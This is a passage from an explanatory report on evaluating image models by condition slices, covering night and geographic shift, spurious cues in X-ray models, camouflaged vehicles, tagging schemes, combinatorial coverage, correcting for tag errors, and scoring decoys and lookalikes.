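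These scores cover only the night slice, with no daytime clips for comparison, so they don't show that night made the models worse. Takken and You did break the results down by city. ChatGPT got 65% of the Buenos Aires clips and 100% of the Tokyo clips right, but there were only 20 clips from each city, and only four of the Tokyo clips show a crossing.

### Unfamiliar places

A model used for years over a wide area will process images from places and times that its training images do not cover. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) compares four models that sort satellite images into 62 kinds of land use, such as schools and shopping malls. The training data were 76,863 images from 2003 to 2013, and the test data were 11,483 other images from those years and 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

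Three of the models were first trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. They got 59% to 61% of the earlier images right, 51% to 53% of the later ones, and 31% to 33% of the later ones from Africa, the region where every model did worst. Li and colleagues report these falls as 7% and 30%, but these are rounded percentage points. The accuracies in their table show falls of 8 points on later images and 28 to 30 points on later images from Africa. In relative terms, the models lost about 13% of their accuracy on later images and nearly half on later images from Africa.

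The larger figure reflects changes in both date and region, because it compares earlier images from every region with later images from Africa alone. The models lost 8 points when the date changed. The other 20 to 22 points are the gap between Africa and the whole world in the later images. Some of that gap might come from the kinds of building shown, since error rates also varied a lot between land uses. For one of the models, Li and colleagues found that accuracy varied little by year alone or by region alone, but substantially across combinations of the two. A tester who checked only one tag at a time would have missed this, as in the invented pond camera example.

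The fourth model was a version of CLIP, which had first learned from 400 million captioned images. It was right on 61% of the earlier images, 56% of the later images and 38% of the later African images. Two of the other models also got 61% of the earlier images right, so accuracy on those images did not show CLIP's advantage. Li and colleagues could still pick it out from the earlier images by using the date, region and other metadata to estimate each model's loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes, on the worst-off group of a given size. CLIP did best on this measure, while the model with the best average loss had the lowest accuracy on later images.

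It might still be that the African images are harder for any model. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets that each involve some such change, tested this for the same satellite data. They trained one model only on the earlier images and another on a mixture that included images from the test period, then tested both on the same later images. Accuracy in the worst region was 32.3% for the first model and 48.6% for the second. The images had not changed, so the missing training data must account for much of the failure. Even the second model was wrong on about half of the images in its worst region, so some of the difficulty may lie in the images themselves. (Li and colleagues took two of their models from this benchmark, so the two studies' similar figures for Africa don't confirm each other independently.)

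An older example is animal recognition in images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals automatically. All the pictures from one camera share much the same background. Koh and colleagues, citing Beery and colleagues (2018), tested how well a model trained on one set of these cameras works on others, using about 203,000 images from 323 cameras. They scored the model by F1, which combines precision and recall, and averaged the score over species so that rare animals counted as much as common ones. The model scored 47.0 on new images from the training cameras and 31.0 on images from other cameras. Koh and colleagues had divided the cameras at random, so the two groups should have been about equally difficult, and the most likely reason for the drop is that the model had not been trained on images from the second group.

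Two image models with very different tasks both did worse on images from places missing from their training data. A model that looks for tumours in tissue slides was right 93.2% of the time on slides from the hospitals in its training data, but 70.3% of the time on slides from another hospital. The second figure is less certain because it varied a good deal between training runs and comes from only one new hospital. Another model, which finds heads of wheat in photographs, was trained on European fields and scored 49.6% on fields elsewhere, mainly in North America. A model whose training included some images from the new fields scored 63.3% on the same kind of test, so the gap can't be explained by the new fields being harder, for example because the wheat grew more densely.

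Koh and colleagues tried three training methods that use the recorded place or date of each image to make models less dependent on it. None fixed the failures that the location records had revealed. On the satellite images, all three did slightly worse than ordinary training in the worst region. On the camera traps, one did slightly better than ordinary training and two did much worse.

### Spurious cues

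One possible reason for failures in new places is that the model learned the background along with the object. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that calls any canine in snow a wolf and any canine on grass a dog.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on the background by changing it and leaving the animal alone. Waterbirds, an artificial set of bird images with altered backgrounds, shows the same kinds of bird over water and over land. If a model recognises waterbirds much less often over land, it must have been using the water. Koh and colleagues consider such datasets useful for controlled experiments but warn that they don't generally reflect the changes that occur in practice. A model that performs well with swapped backgrounds may still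 fail at a new site, where the light, the camera and the animals' behaviour are different too.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a spurious cue that nobody had added on purpose. They examined a published type of model that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays, trained on 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. One of the conditions is pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall and can collapse the lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. While reviewing the model's mistakes, a radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain. He then recorded whether each image in the test set showed a drain.

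The model was scored by the area under the curve of recall against false-alarm rate, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one.

The cases without a drain matter most, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a tool that reads X-rays is most useful when it catches one that nobody has noticed. If a patient has a drain, a doctor has already found and treated the pneumothorax, and it is usually no longer dangerous. In the test set, 80% of the cases had drains, so the overall score of 0.87 mostly describes patients who had little need of the tool. A hospital using the model to find untreated cases would get a score closer to 0.77.

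(The three scores can't all use the same images without pneumothorax. If they did, the overall score would be the average of the other two weighted by the number of cases, about 0.91. The comparison images must therefore have differed between slices, or the published figures contain an error.)

Precision was also higher with a drain (90%) than without one (60%). This is weaker evidence than the gap in area under the curve, because precision depends on prevalence and the area under the curve does not. If most patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, even a crude model that reports a pneumothorax whenever it detects a drain will usually be right. Neither score proves that the model relied on the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that images with drains also had more reliable labels, which alone could raise the score.

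Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found weak slices that involved no misleading cue. In a collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", a model scored 0.91 overall on 714 test cases. It scored 0.98 on cases with metal hardware, such as plates and screws, but only 0.76 on cases of degenerative joint disease. Rarity can't explain this gap, because hardware was present in only 11% of the abnormal cases, while joint disease was present in 43%. One explanation is that hardware is obvious, while worn joints look only subtly different from healthy ones. Another is that the joint-disease cases were often labelled wrongly. A radiologist's review found that the original labels marked only 60% of them as abnormal. A model trained on such labels would learn to ignore the disease, and if the test labels were also wrong, some of its correct answers would be counted as mistakes. The researchers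 thought this weakness unlikely to harm patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

A model that detects hip fractures had weaknesses even though its average performance was almost perfect. It had an area under the curve of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a radiologist sort the fractures by position and appearance.

| Fractures | Number | Share the model found |
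|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 98.1% |
| Pertrochanteric | 319 | 99.7% |
| Subcapital | 169 | 98.7% |
| Cervical | 81 | 91.1% |
| Subtrochanteric | 29 | 95.7% |
| Moderately displaced | 192 | 100% |
| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% |

The first four types after "All" describe where on the upper thigh bone the break is, and the last two describe how it looks, so one fracture can appear in more than one row. Recall was significantly lower for cervical fractures (those across the neck of the bone) and for subtle ones than for fractures overall. The model missed only about 12 fractures, but about seven of them were cervical, a type that made up just 13% of the set. Recall of 91% for cervical fractures is still high, but radiologists spend much of their training on rare and subtle injuries, so a tool that works best on obvious ones is least useful for the cases where they want help.

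### Camouflage

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested how well a detector recognises military vehicles under three kinds of camouflage. They started with GroundingDINO, a detector already trained on large, general image collections, and trained it further on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged vehicle. They found camouflaged examples of seven of these types on the web.

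The score was average precision, averaged over vehicle types and over increasingly strict requirements for how closely a box must fit the vehicle. The detector scored 86.6 out of 100 on 190 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles. It scored 75.4 on 69 photographs of vehicles with multi-spectral camouflage, a covering designed to work against several kinds of sensor. It scored 60.4 on 141 photographs of vehicles under netting and 54.1 on 93 photographs of vehicles covered in foliage. Each score is an average over three training runs, and the scores differ more between camouflage types than between runs.

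Stein and colleagues attribute the order to what each covering hides. Branches and nets break up a vehicle's outline, while multi-spectral camouflage changes the surface but leaves the shape mostly intact. This is plausible, but they had photographs of multi-spectral camouflage for only four of the seven vehicle types. If those four are easier to tell apart, that may partly explain the smaller drop with multi-spectral camouflage.

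Most of the photographs are close-ups taken from the ground, and people can see the vehicles clearly in them. The detector mainly had difficulty identifying the type of vehicle. Six of the seven types have a barrel, a turret, a hull and tracks, so hiding a few details is enough to make the detector confuse them. The experiment is less informative about a tank under a net two kilometres away, which a detector might miss entirely.

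To test whether training could help, Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model, Qwen, to add artificial camouflage to some of the training photographs. The score rose from 54.1 to 74.2 on foliage and from 60.4 to 74.8 on netting, and stayed about the same on uncamouflaged vehicles. Even drawing black bars across the training photographs raised the scores to 58.6 on foliage and 68.5 on netting. Part of the original failure therefore came from a lack of training images of partly covered vehicles, much as some of the drone detectors' failure came from a lack of training images taken in the dark.

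The same training didn't help with multi-spectral camouflage, where the score fell from 75.4 to 70.9. That fall may be chance, since there were only three runs and they varied a good deal, but the results showed none of the large gains seen on the other two types. Qwen didn't reproduce this camouflage convincingly until Stein and colleagues had trained it on 14 pairs of images with and without the covering. Detectors trained on the improved pictures scored up to 79.8 on multi-spectral camouflage, but somewhat lower than before on the other two types. Someone who looked only at the score for all camouflaged vehicles would have preferred the first version, which scored 69.9 against 64.9.

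That combined score, 69.9, is lower than the same detector's score on any of the three kinds of camouflage (74.2, 74.8 and 70.9). Average precision ranks the boxes from all the images together, so a confident mistake on a netted vehicle can rank above a correct answer on one covered in branches. This can pull the total below the score of every slice, which can't happen with an average of accuracies. The slices also contain different mixes of vehicle types. A tester who uses average precision therefore can't treat the total as a weighted average of the slices, or use it to work out the score of a missing slice.

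### Conditions that did little harm

Published failures exaggerate how often a change of condition matters, because researchers look for cases where it does. Koh and colleagues say they chose datasets for *WILDS* only if the change caused a large drop in performance, and left out several realistic changes that did not. Their ten datasets show how bad a failure can be, but estimating what share of conditions cause one would require a different kind of study.

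One of the changes Koh and colleagues left out was a change of location in driving images from BDD100K, the collection on which Mahin and colleagues later trained their detectors. Koh and colleagues tested object recognition across locations and list it among the changes that caused no drop. The detectors of Mahin and colleagues lost half their score or more at night. The two results are compatible because the changes were different, and quite possibly the difficulty of the tasks was too. A model that only has to name the kinds of object in a street scene can miss most of the cars and still correctly report that there are cars, but a detector loses recall with every car it misses.

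The studies that found the worst failures also found conditions that hardly affected performance. In snow, four of the five detectors tested by Mahin and colleagues did no worse on cars than in clear weather, and the fifth lost 0.5%. YOLOv11 detected none of the people in SARD in simulated dusk, but it detected 85.5% of them under the strongest simulated rain, compared with 89.1% in the unaltered images.

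## How should condition tags be chosen and checked?

Before testing, someone has to decide which conditions to record and how to divide each one. A sensible first step is to list the conditions in which people will use the model. Engineers of automated vehicles call this an operational design domain: the roads, weather and traffic in which a vehicle is supposed to drive itself. Two standards, the British BSI PAS 1883 and the international ISO 34503, provide a common vocabulary for describing one. Both divide the conditions into scenery (such as the type of road), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic).

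Where no standard list of conditions exists, testers can ask the people who will use the model which ones to record. For *WiSARD*, Broyles, Hayner and Leung (2022) used drones to photograph volunteers in the wilderness, and consulted rescue workers in Washington State to find sites like those of real searches.

The tester then gives each condition a few mutually exclusive levels and a written rule for choosing between them. A scheme for the invented pond camera might look like this.

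| Tag | Levels | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Light | day, dusk, night | A meter beside the camera reads above 400 lux, 3 to 400 lux, or below 3 lux |
| Terrain | marsh, reeds, meadow, bare bank | Whichever covers most of the visible shore |
| Decoy in view | yes, no | A person checks the image against a log of where the decoys are |

Some tags also need a level for "can't tell", so that annotators don't have to guess.

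### Three real schemes

In *BDD100K*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave three tags to each of 100,000 driving images. Broyles and colleagues used five tags. *Deep Learning Automation Risk* tested an excavator detector and divided the images by nine features.

| Source | Tags |
|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Weather (clear, partly cloudy, overcast, rainy, snowy, foggy); scene (residential, highway, city street, parking lot, gas station, tunnel); time of day (daytime, dawn or dusk, night) |
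| Broyles and colleagues | Terrain (forest, fields, rocky, coastal, snow); time of day (day, night, dawn, dusk); season (four); camera view (above the tree canopy, below it, no canopy); location of people (on trail, off trail, dirt road) |
| *Deep Learning Automation Risk* (2024) | Lighting, weather, environment, view perspective, distance from camera, occlusion, excavator colour, number of excavators, presence of other equipment |

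The excavator scheme mixes conditions that describe the whole image with conditions that describe each object. Lighting is usually the same for everything in view, but distance and occlusion (how much of an object something else hides) can differ for every excavator. An image with one excavator nearby and another far away doesn't fit entirely in either the near or the far slice. People testing detectors can avoid this problem by tagging each object separately.

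The same problem probably affects one of the drone tags. Broyles and colleagues say that every tag except terrain allows only one level per image, but their counts for the location of people add up to 62,955, and the collection has only 55,942 images. Some images may show one person on a trail and another off it. The terrain levels overlap on purpose, since a coast can be rocky. A tester therefore can't average the terrain scores to get the aggregate.

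A scheme can also have levels with hardly any images. The supplement to *BDD100K* (2020) lists 53,525 clear images but only 181 foggy ones, and 61,960 images of city streets but only 40 of gas stations. The six weather counts add up to 88,376, so almost 12% of the images have none of the six weather types. A table of weather slices would omit those images unless the tester added a row for them.

A trial run can help show which tags should be divided more finely. Yu and colleagues trained a detector on 30,000 randomly chosen images. Its average precision was 29.5 out of 100 by day and 26.0 at other times, a larger gap than between city streets (28.7) and other scenes (26.6). The larger gap is a reason to look more closely at light before adding more types of scene, although there may be larger differences within broad groups such as "other scenes".

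### Where to divide day from night

A light meter reading or the camera's recorded exposure settings are a better basis for a lighting tag than the word "night" or the time of day. "Night" can mean a lit city street, as in Vinaykumar and Kamasani's real night images, or a dark hillside. At five in the afternoon, London is dark in December and sunny in June. A forest floor can be dim even at noon, which is why Broyles and colleagues recorded whether the drone was above or below the canopy.

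The best cut-points also depend on the sensor. Thermal cameras can work in complete darkness, but Broyles and colleagues explain that detecting people in thermal images is especially difficult around dawn and dusk, when a person and the ground may give off similar amounts of heat. Merging dusk with night would mix a thermal camera's hard images with many easier ones.

Moving a cut-point can change a slice gap considerably. The invented pond camera is right on 97.1% of its 9,000 day images and 85% of its 1,000 night images, a gap of 12.1 points. Suppose 500 of the day images were taken at dusk, and the camera gets 475 of them right. If the tester counts dusk as night instead, accuracy becomes 97.2% by day and 88.3% at night, and the gap falls to 8.9 points. Neither rule is wrong, but a tester who chooses after seeing the scores can pick the more flattering one, so the tester should write down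 the rule before the test.

Measured quantities, such as distance or size, also need cut-points. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, sorted pedestrians by their size in the image and divided them into ten equal groups. This keeps every slice reasonably large, but the boundaries depend on the test set, so pedestrians in the smallest tenth of one test set may be medium-sized in another. Fixed boundaries, in pixels or metres, make it easier to compare tests.

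Levels can also be too fine. Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, found 21,660 combinations of scanner settings in the records of brain scans from London hospitals. Small changes in a scan's timing don't meaningfully change the image's contrast, so the researchers merged similar settings into 1,415 groups.

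### How many combinations does the test set contain?

Ten tags form 45 pairs. If each tag has four levels, each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, so there are 720 two-way cells. The 120 possible sets of three tags have 64 combinations each, which gives 7,680 three-way cells. Combining all ten tags gives more than a million cells.

The tester doesn't need a separate image for every cell, because each image belongs to 45 two-way cells and 120 three-way cells. Any one pair of tags has 16 combinations, so filling all 720 two-way cells takes at least 16 images, and somewhat more in practice.

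Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible cells that contain at least one image. Software testers developed the idea to check whether they had tried a program's settings together as well as separately. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described ways to measure it for any set of tests, including those whose designers never planned for it. The total leaves out impossible combinations. In general,

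*t*-way coverage = (valid combinations of *t* tag levels that appear in the test set) / (all valid combinations of *t* tag levels)

The pond scheme has 26 two-way cells and 24 three-way cells. Suppose the tester photographed every terrain in every light without decoys, but photographed decoys only in the marsh by day. Every level of every tag appears in the test set, so one-way coverage is 100%. But the set has no decoys at dusk or at night, and none on the other three terrains, so two-way coverage is 21 of 26, or 81%. Three-way coverage is 13 of 24, or 54%. The tester can use the missing cells as a list of what to photograph next.

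A single coverage percentage can hide which pairs of tags are missing combinations of values, so it helps to check each pair. When NIST did this for a set of spacecraft tests, it found that the tests included every possible combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables, and at least three-quarters of the combinations for about 98%.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies the definition to machine learning and counts the correct answer as one of the factors. This is useful for slicing because it reveals slices that lack examples of one of the answers. For example, if none of the test set's night images with decoys also shows a live duck, the tester can measure false alarms on that slice but not recall.

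High coverage doesn't make a test set representative. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) selected test images to cover every two-way, three-way or four-way combination of tags, which spread the images roughly evenly over the tags. The stricter the coverage requirement, the less the selection resembled the training data. To estimate accuracy in deployment, the tester would have to weight each slice's accuracy by how often that slice occurs there.

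Coverage also treats a cell with one image the same as a cell with a thousand, and one image is far too few to estimate accuracy. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines how often each combination occurs, not only whether it occurs. In a pilot study with several older machine-learning methods on one dataset, performance sometimes rose and sometimes fell when the frequencies were uneven, and adding data did not always remove the effect. So a tester can't predict from the counts alone which cells a model will fail in.

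### What wrong tags do to a slice gap

Suppose the pond tester's tags are sometimes wrong. 5% of the 9,000 day images are tagged "night", and 5% of the 1,000 night images are tagged "day". The tagging errors are unrelated to whether the camera is right.

| | Really day | Really night | Total | Right | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged day | 8,550 | 50 | 8,600 | 8,345.5 | 97.0% | 97.1% |
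| Tagged night | 450 | 950 | 1,400 | 1,244.5 | 88.9% | 85.0% |

The counts include half images because they are expected values. Measured night accuracy is almost 4 points too high and day accuracy hardly changes, so the measured gap between day and night shrinks from 12.1 points to 8.1.

Tagging errors distort the night slice more because it is smaller. Five per cent of the 9,000 day images, or 450, are wrongly tagged "night", and they make up almost a third of that slice. The 50 night images wrongly tagged "day" have little effect among 8,550 correctly tagged day images. If the two slices had been the same size, the same error rate would have reduced the gap only to 10.9 points.

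Let *p* be the share of "night" tags that are right, and *q* the share of "day" tags that are right. These are the precisions of the two tags, here 67.9% and 99.4%. Measured night accuracy is a mixture of *p* parts true night accuracy and 1 − *p* parts true day accuracy, and the same reasoning applies to day. Subtracting one from the other gives

measured gap = true gap × (*p* + *q* − 1)

In this case the factor is 0.67, so a third of the gap disappears.

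Tag errors distort combined slices more, because these slices are even smaller and depend on two tags. The camera's true accuracy on the 100 images taken at night with a decoy is 40%. If the decoy tags also have a 5% error rate, and the two kinds of error are independent, about 200 images will carry both tags, but only 90 of them will belong in the slice. Measured accuracy will be 68%. The tester would see a weak slice but wouldn't know that the camera is usually wrong under those conditions.

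### Recorded, human and machine tags

Tags that a camera or its operator records take almost no effort to collect, but they can be wrong. Broyles and colleagues store one file of tags for each folder of images, so if the light changes while a drone is filming one folder, some of its images will have the wrong tag. Avci and colleagues report that scanner records in hospitals are frequently missing, inconsistent or incorrect. They trained a model to judge whether a scan matches its recorded settings, then tested it after putting errors into the records of half the test scans. For large errors, such as a wrong unit, the area under the curve of recall against false-alarm rate was at least 0.976. Subtly wrong or missing entries were harder to find. These errors were simulated, and the mistakes that hospital staff make may differ.

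Human annotation is flexible but expensive. At ten seconds per tag, putting ten tags on 10,000 images would take one person about 280 hours. People also disagree, and Gannamaneni and colleagues note that good human tags usually need written guides and other measures to keep annotators consistent. Some images lack the detail needed to choose a tag. The same researchers left small pedestrians out of their tests partly because neither people nor machines could reliably judge attributes such as age from a few blurred pixels.

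Machine tagging is practical for very large collections, but often inaccurate. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to assign the BDD100K tags, and its accuracy for weather and scene averaged about 50% to 60%. These figures are presumably averages of the accuracy at each level, because always answering "clear" would be right on 61% of the images with one of the six weather types.

Gannamaneni and colleagues assigned tags with CLIP, which can compare a picture with any phrase. For each tag, the tester writes a description of every level, and CLIP picks the one that fits the picture best, so nobody has to train a new classifier. They cut each pedestrian out of the image first so that CLIP would tag the person and not the street. People then checked 60 examples for each level. The table shows the precision of some tags in BDD100K, in Cityscapes (street scenes from German cities) and in RailSem19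 (railway scenes). The figure in brackets is the share of a true gap that would remain, by the formula above.

| Pair of tags | BDD100K | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female, male | 84%, 94% (78%) | 97%, 97% (94%) | 85%, 94% (79%) |
| Adult, young | 95%, 69% (64%) | 99%, 56% (55%) | 97%, 42% (39%) |
| Dark skin, white skin | 82%, 99% (81%) | 55%, 95% (50%) | 56%, 89% (45%) |
| Bright clothes, dark clothes | 81%, 76% (57%) | 85%, 65% (50%) | 79%, 82% (61%) |
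| Blurry, not blurry | 71%, 48% (19%) | 63%, 95% (58%) | 87%, 84% (71%) |

Tagging errors would shrink the measured performance gap between blurry and sharp pedestrians in BDD100K to a fifth of its true size. The same tag works much better on the railway images, so a tester can't rely on precision measured on another collection. A tag can also be precise but miss most cases. In Cityscapes, 85% of CLIP's "bright clothes" tags were right, but it found only 23% of the people in bright clothes and put the rest in the dark slice. CLIP dates from 2021 and newer models may do better, but their tags can be checked the same way. For ten tags with four levels each, checking 60 images per level would take less than seven hours at ten seconds an image.

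### Correcting for wrong tags

Once a tester has estimated the two precisions, some algebra recovers the true accuracy:

true night accuracy = (*q* × measured night accuracy − (1 − *p*) × measured day accuracy) / (*p* + *q* − 1)

For the pond camera, this gives 85% again. The tester won't know *p* exactly, because an estimate from 60 images has a standard deviation of about 6 points. An error of that size would put the corrected accuracy at 84% or 86%, still closer to the truth than the uncorrected 88.9%. The correction becomes unreliable when *p* + *q* − 1 is near zero, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the estimates. For the "blurry" tags in BDD100K, the division would multiply those errors by about five. Gannamaneni and colleagues, who derived this formula for error rates, discard slices where the divisor is close to zero.

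The correction was tested on CelebA, a set of hand-annotated celebrity photographs. A general classifier should have recognised a person in every photograph, and did so in 94.4% of them. According to the human annotations, its most serious weakness was women wearing hats, with an error rate of 69% on 2,947 images. CLIP put 7,393 images in this slice, so at least 60% of them didn't belong there, and the error rate measured on the slice was only 38%. The correction raised that estimate to 61%.

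The correction was less accurate on other slices. For people with a hat and no beard, the error rate was 33% using CLIP's tags, 51% using the human annotations and 69% after correction. The corrected error rate was too high for six of the seven slices that Gannamaneni and colleagues list. They argue that for safety, an overestimate is better than an underestimate. That is reasonable when the aim is to find slices that need a closer look, but comparing two models requires accurate error rates, which require hand-checked tags on the slices that matter.

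### When the tagger and the model fail together

The formula assumes that tagging errors are unrelated to the model's errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true, but they left the correlation out of their correction because estimating it takes a lot of human work. One reason to expect a correlation is that a machine tagger is also an image model. CLIP's tags were worse for pedestrians who were poorly lit or partly hidden, and these conditions also make pedestrians harder to detect.

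For the pond camera, this can make the measured gap too small or too large. Suppose first that the camera was wrong on all 50 night images tagged "day", perhaps because mist made them pale and also hid the duck, while the 450 day images tagged "night" are still a random selection. Measured night accuracy then rises to 91.9%, and the gap shrinks to 4.6 points. The correction gives a night accuracy of 89.7%, but the true value is still 85%.

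Now suppose instead that the wrongly tagged night images are random, but the 450 wrongly tagged day images include all 260 of the camera's daytime errors, because storm clouds caused both the tagger and the camera to make mistakes. Measured night accuracy falls to 71.3%, day accuracy rises to 99.9%, and the gap grows to 28.7 points. If *p* + *q* is between 1 and 2, tagging errors that are independent of the camera's errors can only shrink a gap, but related errors can more than double it.

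A tester can check for this by hand-tagging a sample of images the model got wrong and a sample it got right, all from the same true condition. If the tagger is wrong more often on the images the model got wrong, the correction will be off. In the misty example, a third of the night images that the camera got wrong have the wrong tag, while none of the ones it got right do. For light, a meter is an easier way to avoid the problem, because its errors are less likely to depend on what makes the picture hard to read. No meter can detect a decoy, so that tag needs a reliable log or a person to look at the images.

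## Which errors should be counted in each slice, especially when decoys are present?

Accurate tags let a tester put every image in the right slice, but the tester can still choose a misleading score. The invented pond camera's test set has 100 night images with a decoy, and 40 of them also show a live duck. Two useless cameras would score as follows on these images.

| Camera | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate |
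|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "duck" | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Never answers "duck" | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The camera that never reports anything has the higher accuracy only because most of these images have no live duck. If 60 of the 100 images had one, the other camera would have the higher accuracy.

The pond camera gets 40% of this slice right, the same as a camera that always answers "duck". But it could have reached 40% by finding 20 of the 40 ducks and giving false alarms on 40 of the 60 remaining images, for a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 67%. Or it might find no ducks and give 20 false alarms. A tester who knows only the accuracy can't tell whether the camera misses ducks, mistakes decoys for ducks, or does both.

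Recall and the false-alarm rate together distinguish these cases. Combining the two rates into one number requires deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed duck, which depends on what the camera is for. More false alarms are acceptable when a warden checks every report than when a system counts ducks automatically.

### The four kinds of image in a decoy test

An image can show a target, a decoy, both or neither, and each kind measures something different.

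| Image shows | A "duck" answer is | What the tester can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Duck only | right | recall with no lookalike in view |
| Decoy only | a false alarm | false-alarm rate with a decoy in view |
| Duck and decoy | right, though perhaps for the wrong reason | recall with a decoy in view |
| Neither | a false alarm | false-alarm rate of the background alone |

Suppose the pond camera answers "duck" to every night image with a decoy, and 360 of its 900 night images without a decoy show a duck. The following invented counts fit the camera's original accuracies of 90% and 40%.

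| Night images | With a live duck | Without a live duck |
|---|---|---|
| No decoy | "duck" on 288 of 360 (80%) | "duck" on 18 of 540 (3%) |
| Decoy in view | "duck" on 40 of 40 (100%) | "duck" on 60 of 60 (100%) |

In the right-hand column, adding a decoy raises the false-alarm rate from 3% to 100%. Without the images that show neither object, the tester couldn't tell whether the decoys caused the false alarms or the camera would have reported ducks at night without them.

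The left-hand column is easier to misread because recall is higher with a decoy in view, even though the camera is no better at recognising ducks. It may have reacted to the decoy in all 40 images and ignored the duck, and a classifier's single answer doesn't show which object caused it. Recall on images with both objects is therefore informative only if the camera seldom reacts to a decoy alone. With a detector, the tester can check whether the box is on the duck or the decoy.

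In both comparisons, the images should differ only in whether a decoy is present. If the tester photographs decoys from ten metres and empty water from fifty, the distance may explain part of the difference in results. The tester can avoid this by leaving the camera in place, photographing the scene without and then with the decoy, and repeating this for each terrain and light level. Images with both a decoy and a real duck will still be the hardest to collect, because the tester has to wait for a duck to appear.

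### Birds as decoys for drones

Detectors that watch the sky for drones have a similar problem with birds. Simulation makes it easier to collect all four kinds of image, because the designer decides what is in each scene. In *SimD3*, Pandat, Muvva and colleagues (2026) produced 178,639 synthetic images with 15 models of drone and eight of bird. By their count, 85,566 images show only drones, 51,036 only birds and 42,037 both. There are no images without either, so a tester can measure false alarms on birds but has no baseline from empty scenes. The drone-only count is also doubtful, because 46,086 of those images come from a subset that uses unlabelled flocks of birds as background, so some of them show both.

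The published evaluation makes little use of this design. Pandat and colleagues trained and validated their detectors on 53,083 images that all contain a drone. The better detector had 98.2% precision and 95.6% recall on the synthetic data. Its precision score combines any false alarms caused by birds near a drone with those caused by buildings and trees. Because every image contains a drone, the score also doesn't measure how often the detector would report a drone when there was only a bird in the sky.

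A test can miss mistakes in images that contain both a drone and a decoy, such as a bird. According to *UAV-DETR* (2026), a recent drone detector usually tells birds from drones but sometimes confuses the two when the bird looks very similar to a real drone and is close to it, particularly at low resolution. A tester who checked only whether the detector had reported a drone somewhere in the image would count these mistakes as correct answers.

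Real footage often lacks the labels needed to measure errors on decoys. The Drone-vs-Bird challenge, a competition for drone detectors, gave its 2025 entrants 77 videos in which birds appear frequently but only the drones are labeled. Entrants could count false alarms but couldn't calculate what share of the birds had caused one.

*Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation* (Laroca, dos Santos and Menotti, 2025) describes an entry that finished in the top three. Processing each frame both whole and in four enlarged, overlapping parts raised average precision from 0.55 to 0.74, averaged over seven validation videos. On one video, however, it fell from 0.74 to 0.50. The lookalikes there were distant rocks and plants on a hillside, some of which the researchers occasionally mistook for drones. Enlarging the parts improved recall but lowered precision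 by much more.

Laroca and colleagues also tried adding a second model to check each detection and discard false alarms. It removed many false alarms but also discarded many real drones, and overall performance declined with every model they tried. This filter would have looked like an improvement in a test that used only images of birds.

### Why each type of decoy needs its own score

A detector that copes well with birds may still fail on rocks, so a single score for all decoys can hide a serious weakness. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing how well biometric systems resist fakes such as moulded fingerprints, requires a separate score for each type of fake. Its current edition, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), defines the main error rate as the share of presentations of one "species" of fake that the system wrongly accepts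 as genuine. A species is a class of fakes that share a production method, such as fingerprints made from the same material in the same way but with different ridge patterns.

The standard compares two systems on ten species of fake. One detects 90% of the fakes, catching all of them from nine species and none from the tenth. The other detects 85% of the fakes from each species. The first has the better average, but an attacker who learns of the tenth species can defeat it every time, so it would rate worse in a security analysis. It would be the better system only if attackers could not use the tenth species.

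A second error rate in the standard covers the "most successful" species within a given attack potential, which is a measure of the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. This is narrower than the worst result of the whole test, because a fake that takes a specialist laboratory weeks to make doesn't count when the question is whether an amateur could fool the system.

The same distinction matters for decoys, because some are meant to fool the camera and others are there by chance. Suppose that the pond camera's 1,000 day images with a decoy include 600 with no live duck, 200 for each of three types of decoy. The camera gives false alarms on 5% of the foam decoys, 5% of the plastic ones and 30% of the carved wooden ones, an average of 13%. Someone who wanted to fool the camera would use carved wood if they could get it, so the relevant rate would then be 30%. If hunters left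 the decoys behind, and only one in twenty is carved, the expected rate is about 6%. The tester can calculate either figure from the three separate rates, but not from the average.

No test can include every possible decoy. ISO/IEC 30107-3 warns that results from one set of fakes can't be assumed to hold for another, and that an error rate above zero proves only that a fake can succeed, since a more skilled tester might succeed with it more often. By the same reasoning, a low false-alarm rate on foam decoys doesn't show that the rate would be low on stuffed ducks.

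### Confuser vehicles in radar

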